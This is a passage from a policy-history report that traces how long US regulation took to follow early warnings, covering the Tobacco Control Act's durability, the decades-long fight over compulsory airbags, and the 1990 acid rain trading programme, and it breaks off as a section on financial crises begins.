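The Act gave the FDA power over how companies make, sell and promote tobacco products, and required companies to get authorisation before selling new ones. It banned flavoured cigarettes other than menthol and, from 2010, descriptions such as "light". It also revived the 1996 rules on sales to young people, almost thirteen years after the FDA first issued them. Congress did not allow the agency to ban cigarettes outright.

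### How much had changed before the Act

About 40% of American adults smoked in 1964, including 53% of men. In federal household surveys, the figure was 37% in 1970, about 25% in 1990, 23% in 2000 and just under 21% in 2009. Smoking had roughly halved before the comprehensive regime existed. Higher taxes, bans on indoor smoking, companies' price increases to pay for the settlement, and greater awareness of the danger probably all contributed, though nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

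The 45 years therefore look less like a period of inaction, because local rules and lawsuits did much of what a national regulator might have done. But the delay was still harmful. The Surgeon General's 2014 report concludes that many more people would have avoided an early death if smoking had fallen faster after the warnings of 1950. By 2022 the smoking rate was down to about 12%, but vaping had also spread by then, so that decline cannot all be attributed to the Act either.

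### The international treaty

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took about ten years. The World Health Assembly first asked for a study of a possible treaty in May 1995, governments adopted the text in May 2003, and it came into force in February 2005. When negotiations began, the science was settled and the industry's documents were becoming public, advantages that American campaigners did not have in 1964. The convention is also less demanding than a domestic regime, because it commits governments to pass their own measures and no international body can fine a company that ignores them. The United States signed in 2004, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate for ratification.

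### Has the 2009 regime lasted?

The Act passed the durability test in June 2019, when it had been in force for ten years and its core duties had survived the change to a Republican president in January 2017. Congress strengthened it in December 2019 by raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 nationwide.

Parts of the Act have never taken effect, though. It required the FDA to put graphic warnings on cigarette packs, but seventeen years later American packs still carry none. A court struck down the agency's first rule in 2012, and the FDA issued a new one in 2020 only after health groups obtained a court order. A Texas judge threw out that rule in 2022. An appeal revived it, but another order postponed it in January 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the delay in August 2026. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*, the judges thought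 the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by adding two warnings to those Congress had written. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, lamented the ruling in *Smoke and Mirrors* (Califf, 2026).

The plan to ban menthol cigarettes has also failed. Campaigners petitioned for a ban in 2013, and the FDA proposed one in April 2022, but the Biden administration did not finalise it. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

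Staff cuts in 2025 then removed the director and many employees of the FDA's tobacco centre. The centre did not get a new permanent director until September 2026 (Perrone, 2026, *FDA fills four senior roles*). That November, there were more than a thousand vacancies across the FDA (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

The more serious challenge to the regime concerns the requirement that the FDA authorise products before they are sold. In May 2026 the FDA published a six-page policy that lets companies launch some e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches before it has fully reviewed them. Two officials who enforce the vaping rules told the Associated Press that they and their colleagues learned of the policy the night before (*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). Paediatricians, health groups and parents sued in July, arguing that the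 policy bypasses the review the statute requires (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

The FDA has also lost in court for being too strict. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned its refusals to authorise flavoured vaping products, more than 1.2 million of them according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026). The judges held that the agency had in effect made a general rule without first consulting the public (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*).

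Most of these disputes concern products that hardly existed in the American market in 2009, and the Act's main restrictions on cigarettes remain in force, so the regime still counts as durable. It would look less durable in 2026 under a stricter test that required the regulator to apply the Act's central duties to every product the Act covers.

### The five milestones

By the main count, US tobacco control took 45 years to get from organised demand to a comprehensive regime. The count starts in 1964 because the official call for remedial action, the first national antismoking coalition and congressional hearings on binding rules all date from that year. The 1961 letter had asked only for a commission. Counting the 1998 settlement as a comprehensive regime would shorten the period to 34 years, but the settlement was a contract with no regulator behind it, so it does not fit the definition.

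| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1950 | Case-control studies link smoking to lung cancer |
| Organised demand | 1964 | Surgeon General's report, national coalition and congressional hearings |
| First binding rule | July 1965 | Labelling Act, in force from January 1966 |
| Comprehensive regime | June 2009 | Tobacco Control Act |
| Durability test | June 2019 | Ten years in force, after a change of governing party in 2017 |

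## Why did car safety law pass in 1966 but airbags become compulsory only in the late 1990s?

Congress took 45 years to give a federal agency general power over cigarettes. It acted much faster on cars, and both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 with no votes against. But it took another 32 years before every new car and light truck had to have airbags. For most of that time the government argued over one regulation, which it issued, postponed, suspended and withdrew before Congress wrote the requirement into law.

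### Groundwork before 1965

In the first half of the twentieth century, most people who worked on road safety blamed drivers for nearly all accidents. A conference that President Franklin Roosevelt appointed in 1936 reported instead that engineering would protect drivers better than policing, and asked manufacturers to build safer car bodies voluntarily. The industry ignored the conference, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a detailed history by a former insurance executive whose company supported airbag rules.

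Better evidence came from crash research. Cornell Medical School helped the Indiana State Police collect data on rural crashes, and a 1952 report found that most fatal crashes involved people thrown out of the car. Most of those who died inside had hit a door, the steering assembly or the windscreen. In late 1955 the American Medical Association, which would oppose cigarette warning labels nine years later, urged the president to seek a national body to "approve and regulate automobile construction".

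William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, approached crash injuries much as he would a disease. He and a colleague argued that injuries came from a "second collision", when the occupant hits the inside of the car, and that engineers could soften it, whatever caused the first. He also thought that protection worked best when people did not have to do anything, as with pasteurised milk. Through his job Haddon met Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an aide to the state's governor, and Moynihan brought this research to a wider public.

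Manufacturers had a commercial reason to resist. Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety, and far more buyers wanted its optional seat belts than it had planned for. But Chevrolet outsold Ford early in the model year. Many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell cars, though some Ford executives thought sales would have been lower without the campaign.

Kenneth Roberts, the Alabama Democrat who ran the House hearings from 1956, did most of the work in Congress. His main bill covered only cars that the federal government bought. The House passed it in three successive sessions, and the Senate passed it in 1964 after Roberts agreed to support Senator Warren Magnuson's bill on medical care for fishermen. Roberts lost his seat that November. In June 1965 the government's purchasing agency listed 17 safety features that its 1967 cars would need.

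States were also acting. After New York passed a seat belt law, the major manufacturers announced in 1961 that all their 1962 models would have belt anchorages, and they made front lap belts standard from January 1964. Mass production requires uniformity, so the prospect of different state standards made a federal law easier for the companies to accept.

### How the Act passed

Ribicoff, a newly elected senator, held his hearings in 1965 partly because of a review of a collection of research that Haddon had edited. Moynihan, by then at the Labor Department, had hired Ralph Nader as a consultant, and Nader helped Ribicoff's staff plan the hearings. In July, on national television, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors (GM) how much the company had spent on safety research. They said $1.2 million, in a year when GM made a $1.7 billion profit. GM later insisted the right figure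 for safety was $193 million.

Nader's book came out that November and sold steadily, but it became a bestseller only after GM tried to discredit him. GM had hired an investigator, who questioned Nader's friends and relatives about his private life and his attitude to Jews. In February 1966, as Weingroff recounts, a guard in a Senate building reported two men asking where Nader had gone. Ribicoff's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, responded that a strong safety bill had just passed, although Congress had not yet voted on one. GM's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing on 22 March.

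The GM scandal probably did more to strengthen the car safety bill than to create it. Johnson had sent his proposal to Congress on 2 March, a week before GM admitted to the investigation. His version let the government set standards only if, after two years, it found existing ones inadequate, while the Senate's leaders on the issue wanted compulsory standards straight away. Manufacturers offered voluntary standards in return for an exemption from antitrust law, but after the scandal they stopped opposing compulsory standards in principle and bargained over the details.

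Conditions also favoured the 1966 law. Road deaths had risen from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966, while car sales and profits were high, so the industry could not claim that it was unable to afford safety measures. In an April 1966 Gallup poll, only 29% of respondents wanted the industry alone to set safety standards. Only the dispute over criminal penalties reached a floor vote, and both houses rejected the penalties.

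The Act provided for federal safety standards, which overrode inconsistent state ones, and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. Each standard had to be "practicable", meet a need for safety and use "objective terms". It was also supposed to specify how well a car must perform, for instance in a crash test, and leave the design to the manufacturer. These conditions drew little attention in 1966, but they shaped most of what followed.

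### Standard 208 and its moving deadline

Haddon became the first head of the new agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency's seat belt rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, had limited effect because only about a fifth of motorists wore their belts. The agency then turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action by them. One kind was a belt attached to the door that automatically closed around the occupant. The other was the airbag, which John Hetrick had patented in 1953. A sensor had to detect the crash and a gas had to fill the bag within about 40 milliseconds, before the occupant hit the interior.

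| Decision | Deadline for passive restraints in cars |
|---|---|
| First proposal, July 1969 | January 1972 |
| Detailed proposal, May 1970 | January 1973 |
| First "final" rule, November 1970 | July 1973 for front seats |
| Revised rule, March 1971 | August 1973 for front seats |
| Delay proposed in October 1971 | August 1975 |
| Further delay, 1975 | August 1976 |
| Secretary Coleman's decision, December 1976 | None |
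| Secretary Adams's rule, 1977 | Model years 1982 to 1984 |
| Secretary Lewis's delay, April 1981 | September 1982 for large cars |
| Withdrawal, October 1981 | None |
| Secretary Dole's rule, July 1984 | Phased in from September 1986 |
| Act of Congress, December 1991 | Airbags compulsory, fully in force September 1998 |

Some early caution was reasonable. At a public meeting in August 1969, GM described a test in which an inflating airbag threw back a dummy the size of a six-year-old with lethal force. Ford tried to demonstrate an airbag outside the same meeting, but it failed to inflate when an engineer pressed the button. In June 1970, however, GM offered to make airbags standard in all its cars and light trucks by the 1975 model year. Even if that schedule was several years too optimistic, engineering problems cannot explain a delay until 1998.

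Politics explains much more of the delay. In April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained about safety costs to President Richard Nixon in a meeting that Nixon secretly taped. His aide John Ehrlichman testified in 1994 that Nixon then told him to have the transportation secretary, John Volpe, stop the airbag rules. Albaum found a memo from another aide, Peter Flanigan, that supports this account. Volpe objected but had to negotiate. The resulting compromise postponed the passive restraint requirement until August 1975. From August 1973, it let manufacturers fit an ignition interlock instead, which stopped a car from starting unless the people in front had fastened their belts.

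Manufacturers challenged the passive restraint requirement anyway. In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist. But the judges found that the agency had described its crash-test dummy too loosely for different laboratories to get the same result. The dummy's neck, for instance, was not flexible enough. The agency therefore had to revise its test.

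Most manufacturers chose the interlock for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Congress banned it in 1974, along with any belt warning that buzzed for more than eight seconds, although safety advocates thought interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. Congress also gave itself a veto over future standards that required more than seat belts.

William Coleman, President Gerald Ford's transportation secretary, found passive restraints feasible and affordable but expected the public to reject them too. In December 1976 he suspended the requirement in favour of a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, restored it within months. Congress let the new rule stand, and an appeals court upheld it.

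### The withdrawal and the State Farm case

President Ronald Reagan's administration reopened the rule in February 1981, citing the car industry's financial troubles, and withdrew it that October. The agency still had faith in airbags. In 1977 it had expected manufacturers to put them in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 they were planning automatic belts for about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached, so the agency decided it could no longer justify a rule that would cost about $1 billion.

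Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in June 1983. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, counted roughly 60 rulemaking notices in the standard's history. All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered requiring airbags alone, the obvious remedy if detachable automatic belts were useless. By five votes to four, the Court also found that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. Someone who reattaches an automatic belt stays protected on later trips, so occasional users might end up belted most of the time.

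The decision is famous among lawyers because it made withdrawing a rule subject to the same scrutiny as issuing one. But it only sent the matter back to the agency, without ordering anyone to install airbags, and the agency could still have abandoned the rule with a better explanation.

Elizabeth Dole, the next transportation secretary, issued a compromise in July 1984. The rule, as the Justice Department later told the Supreme Court, phased passive restraints into all new cars over four years from September 1986. But the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws that met Dole's conditions by 1989. Manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to support belt laws. Only 12.5% of occupants wore belts in 1984, according to NHTSA, and only one state required everyone to do so. The new laws probably saved many lives, but too few met Dole's conditions,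 so the passive restraint requirement stayed.

The rule still allowed automatic belts, but airbags prevailed because customers thought they were safer, and by the early 1990s they were helping to sell cars. Manufacturers that were already fitting airbags had much less reason to oppose a law requiring them. In December 1991 Congress required airbags on both sides of the front seat in cars and light trucks, and the requirement took full effect on 1 September 1998, according to *Federal legislation makes airbags mandatory*.

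By then airbags had killed or injured some children and small adults, much as GM's early tests had suggested. Manufacturers and regulators responded by advising people to put children in the back seat and by introducing less forceful airbags. A rule in the early 1970s would have run into the same problem, with cruder airbags and far fewer people wearing seat belts, so not all of the delay was wasted.

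### Did the courts push the agency towards recalls?

Mashaw and Harfst see the airbag dispute as part of a wider retreat. The agency lost six of the ten cases against its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, but manufacturers could sue before anyone had used the technology, so the evidence often did not exist. The agency lost its antilock brake standard this way.

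Recalls were much easier. Courts let the agency prove a defect by showing that more than a handful of safety parts had failed. It didn't have to show why they failed or that anyone was hurt. The 1974 law that banned interlocks also made manufacturers pay for the repairs and doubled the penalties. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to 39 million in 1976–80. Yet a federal survey in 2008 attributed only 2.4% of accidents to vehicle failure, so Mashaw and Harfst think the agency shifted its effort to work that could do less good.

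Others share Coglianese's doubts about this account. Jason and Susan Yackee, who studied federal regulation from 1950 to 1990, are sceptical of the general claim that legal procedures paralyse agencies. Critics also point out that few lawsuits have ever challenged NHTSA's rules. Mashaw and Harfst answer that the lawsuits were concentrated in the early years, when the rules were ambitious, and that companies do not sue over rules that require what they already do.

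McDonald (2009) says in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* that nobody knows whether the safety benefits of recalls justify their costs. But Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva estimate, using an economic model, that recalling a type of car reduces its accidents by about 10%, which would make the shift to recalls less of a loss.

The history of Standard 208 supports only part of Mashaw and Harfst's argument. The 1972 ruling was a setback, but judges upheld the rule in 1979 and blocked its withdrawal in 1983. The White House and transportation secretaries caused the longest delays, in 1971, 1976 and 1981. Mashaw and Harfst can explain this because their "legal culture" includes Congress and the president as well as the courts. But with a definition that broad, it is hard to think of a delay that would count against their theory.

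The better explanation of the airbag delay is that supporters had to win again under each new administration, usually in technical proceedings that few voters followed. The 1966 Act had needed only one win, which came when the industry was embarrassed and the public was watching. The same gap between passing a law and writing its rules opened after the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010.

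### What the delay cost

In 1977 the agency estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In 1980 it estimated that they would save 9,000 lives a year once every car had them. Multiplying these figures by the years of delay would exaggerate the harm, because old cars stay on the road for many years and the agency assumed that few people would wear ordinary belts, which became less true after states passed belt laws. Even so, a delay of several years very likely led to thousands of deaths.

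The national death rate is a poor measure of any one rule's effect. It fell from about 5.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.6 in 1998, but it had been falling for decades before the Act. Annual deaths also fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to 45,000 in 1974, when hardly any cars had airbags. That drop came as an oil embargo discouraged driving and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

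### Automatic emergency braking

The current dispute over automatic emergency braking looks similar to the one over airbags. In May 2024 NHTSA issued Standard 127, which requires new light vehicles to warn of a forward collision and brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. It amended the rule that November after manufacturers and others asked for changes. The incoming Trump administration then ordered a freeze on new rules, and *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the amendments.

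The car industry had already challenged the standard in court in January 2025. A month later the government asked the judges to pause the case while it reviewed the standard, and the case was still on hold in 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. Manufacturers still have to comply by September 2029, more than five years after the rule came out, unless the agency or the court changes it first. Many cars already brake automatically, so the lawsuit suggests the standard requires more than the industry was planning to provide.

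### Milestones for the Act and for airbags

| Milestone | Car safety statute | Compulsory airbags |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | About 1936: Roosevelt's conference calls for safer car bodies | 1967: estimates show that few Americans wear the belts in their cars |
| Organised demand | July 1956 (House hearings) or March 1965 (Senate hearings) | July 1969: agency proposes passive restraints |
| First binding rule | By 1961: New York's seat belt law | August 1973: passive restraints or interlocks, until Congress bans interlocks in 1974 |
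| Comprehensive regime | September 1966 | December 1991, fully in force September 1998 |
| Durability test | September 1976 | September 2008, after a change of governing party in 2001 |

Airbags took 22 years to get from the first proposal to an Act of Congress, and 29 years to become compulsory in every new car and light truck. The 1966 law took at most ten years to get from first proposal to Act.

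## What held up US acid rain controls until 1990?

Congress argued for most of the 1980s over who should pay for acid rain controls, and passed a law only in 1990. Coal contains sulphur, so power stations that burn it release sulphur dioxide. The gas turns into sulphuric acid in the air and comes down in rain, snow or dry particles, sometimes hundreds of miles away. Nitrogen oxides from power stations and vehicles also contribute. Smokers and drivers themselves bore much of the risk from cigarettes and cars, but the people who lost fish to acid rain often lived in a different state or country from the people who bought the electricity.

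### The discovery

Acid rain reached the public on 24 October 1967, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published an article about it in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. He had found from measurements by a European network of weather stations that rain was becoming more acidic. Within weeks, Sweden's government raised the matter with the OECD, a club of rich countries. According to IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *Acid Rain* (2018), members of the OECD's air pollution committee replied that sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. They agreed to look into it only after a Swede, Göran Persson, pointed out that radioactive fallout from Chinese bomb tests had crossed continents.

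Sweden then prepared a study for the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm. It warned that half of the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years if emissions kept growing as they had. It also estimated that sulphur pollution was killing 600 to 800 people a year in Sweden, but this got much less attention than the harm to fish.

In 1963, Gene Likens and his colleagues collected rain in the United States that was roughly 100 times more acidic than they expected, as Likens recalls in the Science History Institute's *Whatever Happened to Acid Rain*. They did not know why. In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, Schindler (1992) credits a 1972 paper by Likens's group with proving that acid rain was widespread in North America. That year, two other researchers documented how quickly it destroyed fish populations.

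### Who would pay

Earlier regulation had made acid rain worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to limits on sulphur dioxide in the air around power stations, and electricity companies met them partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys, which carried the gas far downwind. The Act's limits on power station emissions applied only to new stations, so owners had a reason to keep old ones running. Joskow and Schmalensee calculate in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* that generating units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants produced 83% of power stations' sulphur dioxide in 1985.

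Most of these old plants were in the Midwest and Appalachia. In the mid-1980s Ohio's power stations emitted about 2.3 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year and Vermont's about 200 tons. The damage was mostly in New England, New York's Adirondack Mountains and southeastern Canada. A law would therefore raise electricity bills in Ohio to protect lakes elsewhere. It would also threaten the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal, because power stations could switch to cleaner coal from Wyoming and Montana.

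Even members of Congress who wanted a law could not agree on one. Some bills proposed a national electricity tax to spread the cost, but western and northeastern states did not want to pay for the Midwest's clean-up. Other bills would have required power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gas. That would have protected miners of high-sulphur coal, but western states objected because scrubbers took away the advantage of their low-sulphur coal.

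### Talks with Canada

In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention in Geneva on cross-border air pollution. It set up cooperation on research and monitoring but did not require anyone to cut emissions by a given amount. In June 1980 Congress passed the Acid Precipitation Act, which created a ten-year research effort, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). That August the United States and Canada signed a memorandum promising to negotiate their own treaty.

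The talks with Canada broke down in 1982. The Canadians wanted to limit sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kilograms per hectare a year, because they had found no acidic lakes in places that received less. Riordan, one of the American negotiators, writes in *Acid Deposition* that his side thought this too simple. Some Scandinavian lakes seemed to have turned acidic at only 10 kilograms, and nobody could say how many other lakes were affected because researchers had concentrated on known trouble spots.

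Schindler, a Canadian lake scientist, remembers it differently. He says the Reagan administration replaced the experienced American scientists on the negotiating team with junior ones, most of whom doubted that acid rain was a problem. Both accounts may be right, since the gaps in the evidence were real and suited an administration that opposed controls. But the two sides agreed that sulphur from the air had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about 100 Canadian ones. Riordan notes that even a perfect count of lakes would not have settled how much to spend on saving them.

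### The bills that failed

Members of Congress introduced acid rain bills throughout the 1980s, most of them designed to cut annual emissions by 6 to 12 million tons. In April 1986 a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill with 150 co-sponsors. One of them, Gerry Sikorski, said that "the acid rain train is leaving the station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bipartisan Acid Rain Control Bill Introduced in House*. The bill eventually had 171 co-sponsors, but the full committee never voted on it.

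John Dingell of Michigan had chaired that committee, Energy and Commerce, since 1981. He blocked every bill that would have reopened the Clean Air Act, mainly because such a bill would probably also have tightened exhaust standards for cars. In the Senate, George Mitchell of Maine got a bill through committee in 1987, but the majority leader, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, kept it off the floor. President Reagan opposed new controls too.

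Mitchell spent much of 1988 negotiating with Byrd, the mineworkers' union and environmental groups. As he weakened the bill to win over its opponents, he began to lose its supporters, and he gave up in October. Kilgore (1989) reports in *Muddling Through* that Mitchell and several House Democrats blamed both industry and environmentalists for refusing to compromise. The environmentalists argued that a weak law would be worse than a short wait, because Congress would not return to the subject for years after passing one. Congress passed acid rain controls two years later, in 1990.

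### Did the research programme inform the law or postpone it?

NAPAP's annual budget rose from $17 million in 1982 to about $86 million in 1987, under a president who was generally hostile to environmental regulation. *Acid Rain* (1987), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the programme had still not issued the assessment due in 1985. Its annual reports were also late, and they contained no policy recommendations because officials thought the science was too uncertain.

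The assessment finally appeared later in 1987 and played down the problem. It counted lakes as damaged only if their pH was below 5. Lower pH means more acid, and each whole step is a tenfold difference. Several research teams had already found harm to wildlife below pH 6. Schindler's group, for example, had acidified a lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05 and found that it lost about a third of its species, yet NAPAP would have classed that lake as undamaged. The programme's director resigned, and a programme representative soon withdrew the summary at a congressional hearing. Schindler had a personal stake in the dispute, as the report had ignored his work, but NAPAP's final report accepted the threshold of 6.

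The ecologist Orie Loucks goes further in *Science or politics NAPAP and Reagan*, charging that the programme's apparent goal was to support an earlier decision to postpone controls. Riordan defends the choice to do research first. Supporters of that choice expected research to close the critical gaps in knowledge within ten years, and thought widespread new damage unlikely in the meantime.

NAPAP seems to have had little influence on the 1990 law. Schmalensee, who helped prepare the White House proposal and negotiate it with the Senate, writes with Joskow that the programme had "no visible effect" on the debates of 1990. Russell, in *NAPAP*, calls it a scientific success that had almost no influence on the law, partly because it communicated its findings late and badly. Johnson, in *Confronting Acid Rain*, presents it as a model of science and government working together, and IVL Swedish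 Environmental Research Institute says its results opened the way to controls. These favourable accounts are hard to reconcile with the timing, because the White House announced its proposal in June 1989, before NAPAP had finished.

NAPAP therefore delayed the law more than it shaped it, though it was probably a secondary cause of the delay. Dingell was protecting carmakers and Byrd was protecting miners, and neither motive depended on how many lakes were acidic. NAPAP gave other politicians a respectable reason to wait.

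### What changed between 1988 and 1990

George H. W. Bush won the 1988 election after promising to be "the Environmental President", and Mitchell replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. Both Bush and Mitchell wanted a law, so the opponents of controls had lost two of the three people who could stop a bill. Only Dingell, who kept his committee, remained. Employment in eastern coal mines had also fallen, from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990.

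The Environmental Defense Fund had meanwhile circulated a plan to let power stations trade the right to emit sulphur. Trading was expected to make the cuts cheaper. It also suited a president who had called for market solutions, and gave him an environmental group as an ally. The group wanted a cut of 12 million tons from 1980 levels, and the administration settled on 10 million.

The bill still nearly failed. Bush threatened to veto the Senate committee's version because of its cost, and Mitchell moved the talks behind closed doors in February 1990. Byrd then proposed an amendment to give generous payments to miners who lost their jobs. Bush had said he would veto that too, and the amendment lost by one vote. Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that two conservative senators with no such miners in their states voted for it hoping to provoke the veto. After that the bill passed easily, by 89 votes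 to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House. In the advocacy coalition framework, the election was an external event that opened the way to a negotiated agreement.

### How Title IV works

The acid rain programme is Title IV of the 1990 amendments. It limits the total sulphur dioxide that power stations may emit and lets their owners decide where and how to make the cuts. Each allowance permits emitting one ton. The government gives each generating unit a fixed number of allowances every year, and after the year the owner must hand back one for every ton the unit emitted. Owners can sell spare allowances or bank them for later. An owner who runs short must pay a penalty, originally $2,000 for each excess ton, and make up the excess with further cuts.

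The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered 263 of the dirtiest units. The second began in 2000 and covered about 3,200, nearly every fossil-fuelled unit on the mainland. It set a permanent cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what these units had emitted in 1980, though bonus allowances raised the total slightly until 2009. Trading depends on instruments in the chimneys that measure emissions continuously. Without them, a company could sell allowances for cuts it had never made.

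Congress gave the allowances away, and members fought hard over who would get them because people expected them to be worth about $5 billion a year. The second phase alone had some 30 allocation rules. But another clause scaled every share down to fit the overall total, so a senator could get more for one state only by leaving less for the others.

Two imaginary plants in the first phase each burn enough coal to produce 40 trillion British thermal units (Btu) of heat a year. Each emits 4 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, or 80,000 tons a year. The basic formula allowed 2.5 pounds per million Btu, which gives each plant 50,000 allowances, so each is 30,000 tons over. Plant A can cut emissions for $150 a ton by switching to cleaner coal, while Plant B would have to spend $450 a ton on a scrubber. Plant A cuts 60,000 tons, twice what it needs to, and sells its 30,000 spare allowances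 to Plant B at $250 each.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions without trading (tons) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost without trading | $4.5 million | $13.5 million | $18 million |
| Emissions with trading (tons) | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost with trading | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $9 million |

Plant A spends $9 million on cleaner coal and gets $7.5 million back from plant B. Total emissions are the same as they would be without trading, at half the cost, but people downwind of plant B see no improvement. In practice, trading did not produce significant pollution "hot spots" of this kind, though critics had feared it would.

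### Emissions and costs against the forecasts

Power stations emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Their emissions fell below the permanent cap in 2007. In the early 1980s, opponents had warned that controls would probably cost as much as $4 billion a year. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, put the actual cost at $0.5 to $2 billion. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure was for different bills.

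Trading was only partly responsible for the cuts in emissions. Congress had deregulated rail freight by 1980, which made it much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. Emissions from the plants in the programme were already falling before it began, and cheaper rail freight accounts for about a third of the cuts in the programme's early years. Estimates of how much money trading saved range from 15% to 90%, depending on which conventional rules it is compared with.

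Lakes recovered more slowly than scientists had hoped, but later studies valued the programme's total benefits at $59 to $116 billion a year. More than 95% of that came from better human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage the lungs and heart. Almost nobody had expected these health benefits, though Schmalensee and Stavins go too far in calling them "completely unanticipated", because Sweden had already estimated deaths from the pollution in 1972. The delay of the 1980s therefore did far more harm than people realised when they were debating the damage to fish and trees.

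### The market collapsed but the law remained

Title IV did not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tighten the cap when the evidence on health improved. In 2005 President George W. Bush's administration tried to do so through a separate regulation, which required many plants to hand in extra allowances for each ton. The price of an allowance rose from $273 at the 2004 auction to more than $1,200. North Carolina and others sued, and in July 2008 a federal appeals court struck the regulation down because the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from spoiling its neighbours' air, which unlimited trading across state lines could not guarantee. After the ruling, the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in one day.

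The Obama administration's replacement, issued in 2011, set separate limits for each state and allowed little trading between them. Plants that had to meet these tighter limits no longer needed the old allowances, which sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

Emissions kept falling anyway, from 5.17 million tons in 2010 to 0.60 million in 2024, according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025). Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, reports that coal plants' emissions then rose 18% in 2025, to 705,000 tons. The 1990 cap could not prevent this rise, because 705,000 tons is only about 8% of the cap.

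Title IV is still in force in 2026. The penalty rises with inflation and is about $5,200 a ton this year, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025). The programme easily passes the durability test, but its main limit is now so loose that emissions stay low mainly because of other rules and the decline of coal.

### Europe's sulphur protocols

European governments agreed on binding cuts five years before Congress did. Around 1980 German scientists warned that air pollution was killing forests, and West Germany, which had been reluctant, came to support cuts. In Helsinki in 1985 a large group of countries from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a protocol to the Geneva convention that committed them to cutting their sulphur emissions by 30%. Britain and the United States did not sign.

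The protocol was easier to agree on partly because it was weaker. It bound governments rather than power stations, and no regulator could fine a government that missed the target. Bedrich Moldan, a Czech scientist, recalls that Czechoslovakia signed although a 30% cut was clearly impossible there. Czech emissions fell by almost 90% in the ten years after communist rule ended in 1989. A second protocol in 1994 replaced the flat percentage with targets based on "critical loads", the amount of acid that each area's soils and lakes can absorb without damage. The convention became a model for later treaties, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

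### The five milestones

Organised demand for American controls began in August 1980 if we count the memorandum with Canada, which called for lower emissions, or in about 1982 if we count only the push for bills in Congress. The main count, from that demand to the controls of 1990, is therefore eight to ten years.

| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | October 1967 in Europe, 1972 in North America | Odén's article; paper by Likens and colleagues |
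| Organised demand | August 1980 or about 1982 | Memorandum with Canada; push for bills in Congress |
| First binding rule | November 1990 | Title IV, the first federal limits aimed at acid rain |
| Comprehensive regime | November 1990 | The same law, with cuts required from January 1995 |
| Durability test | November 2000 | Ten years after enactment, with a change of governing party in 1993 |

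## Did financial crises produce regulation quickly?

Congress has passed its biggest financial laws within a few years of a crash. The Banking Act of 1933 came less than four years after the stock market collapsed in October 1929, and the Dodd-Frank Act came 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Measured from the crisis, both took less time than the acid rain law. But most of the ideas in these laws were older than the crises. Members of Congress had been proposing to insure bank deposits since 1886, 47 years before the Banking Act.

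### Deposit insurance

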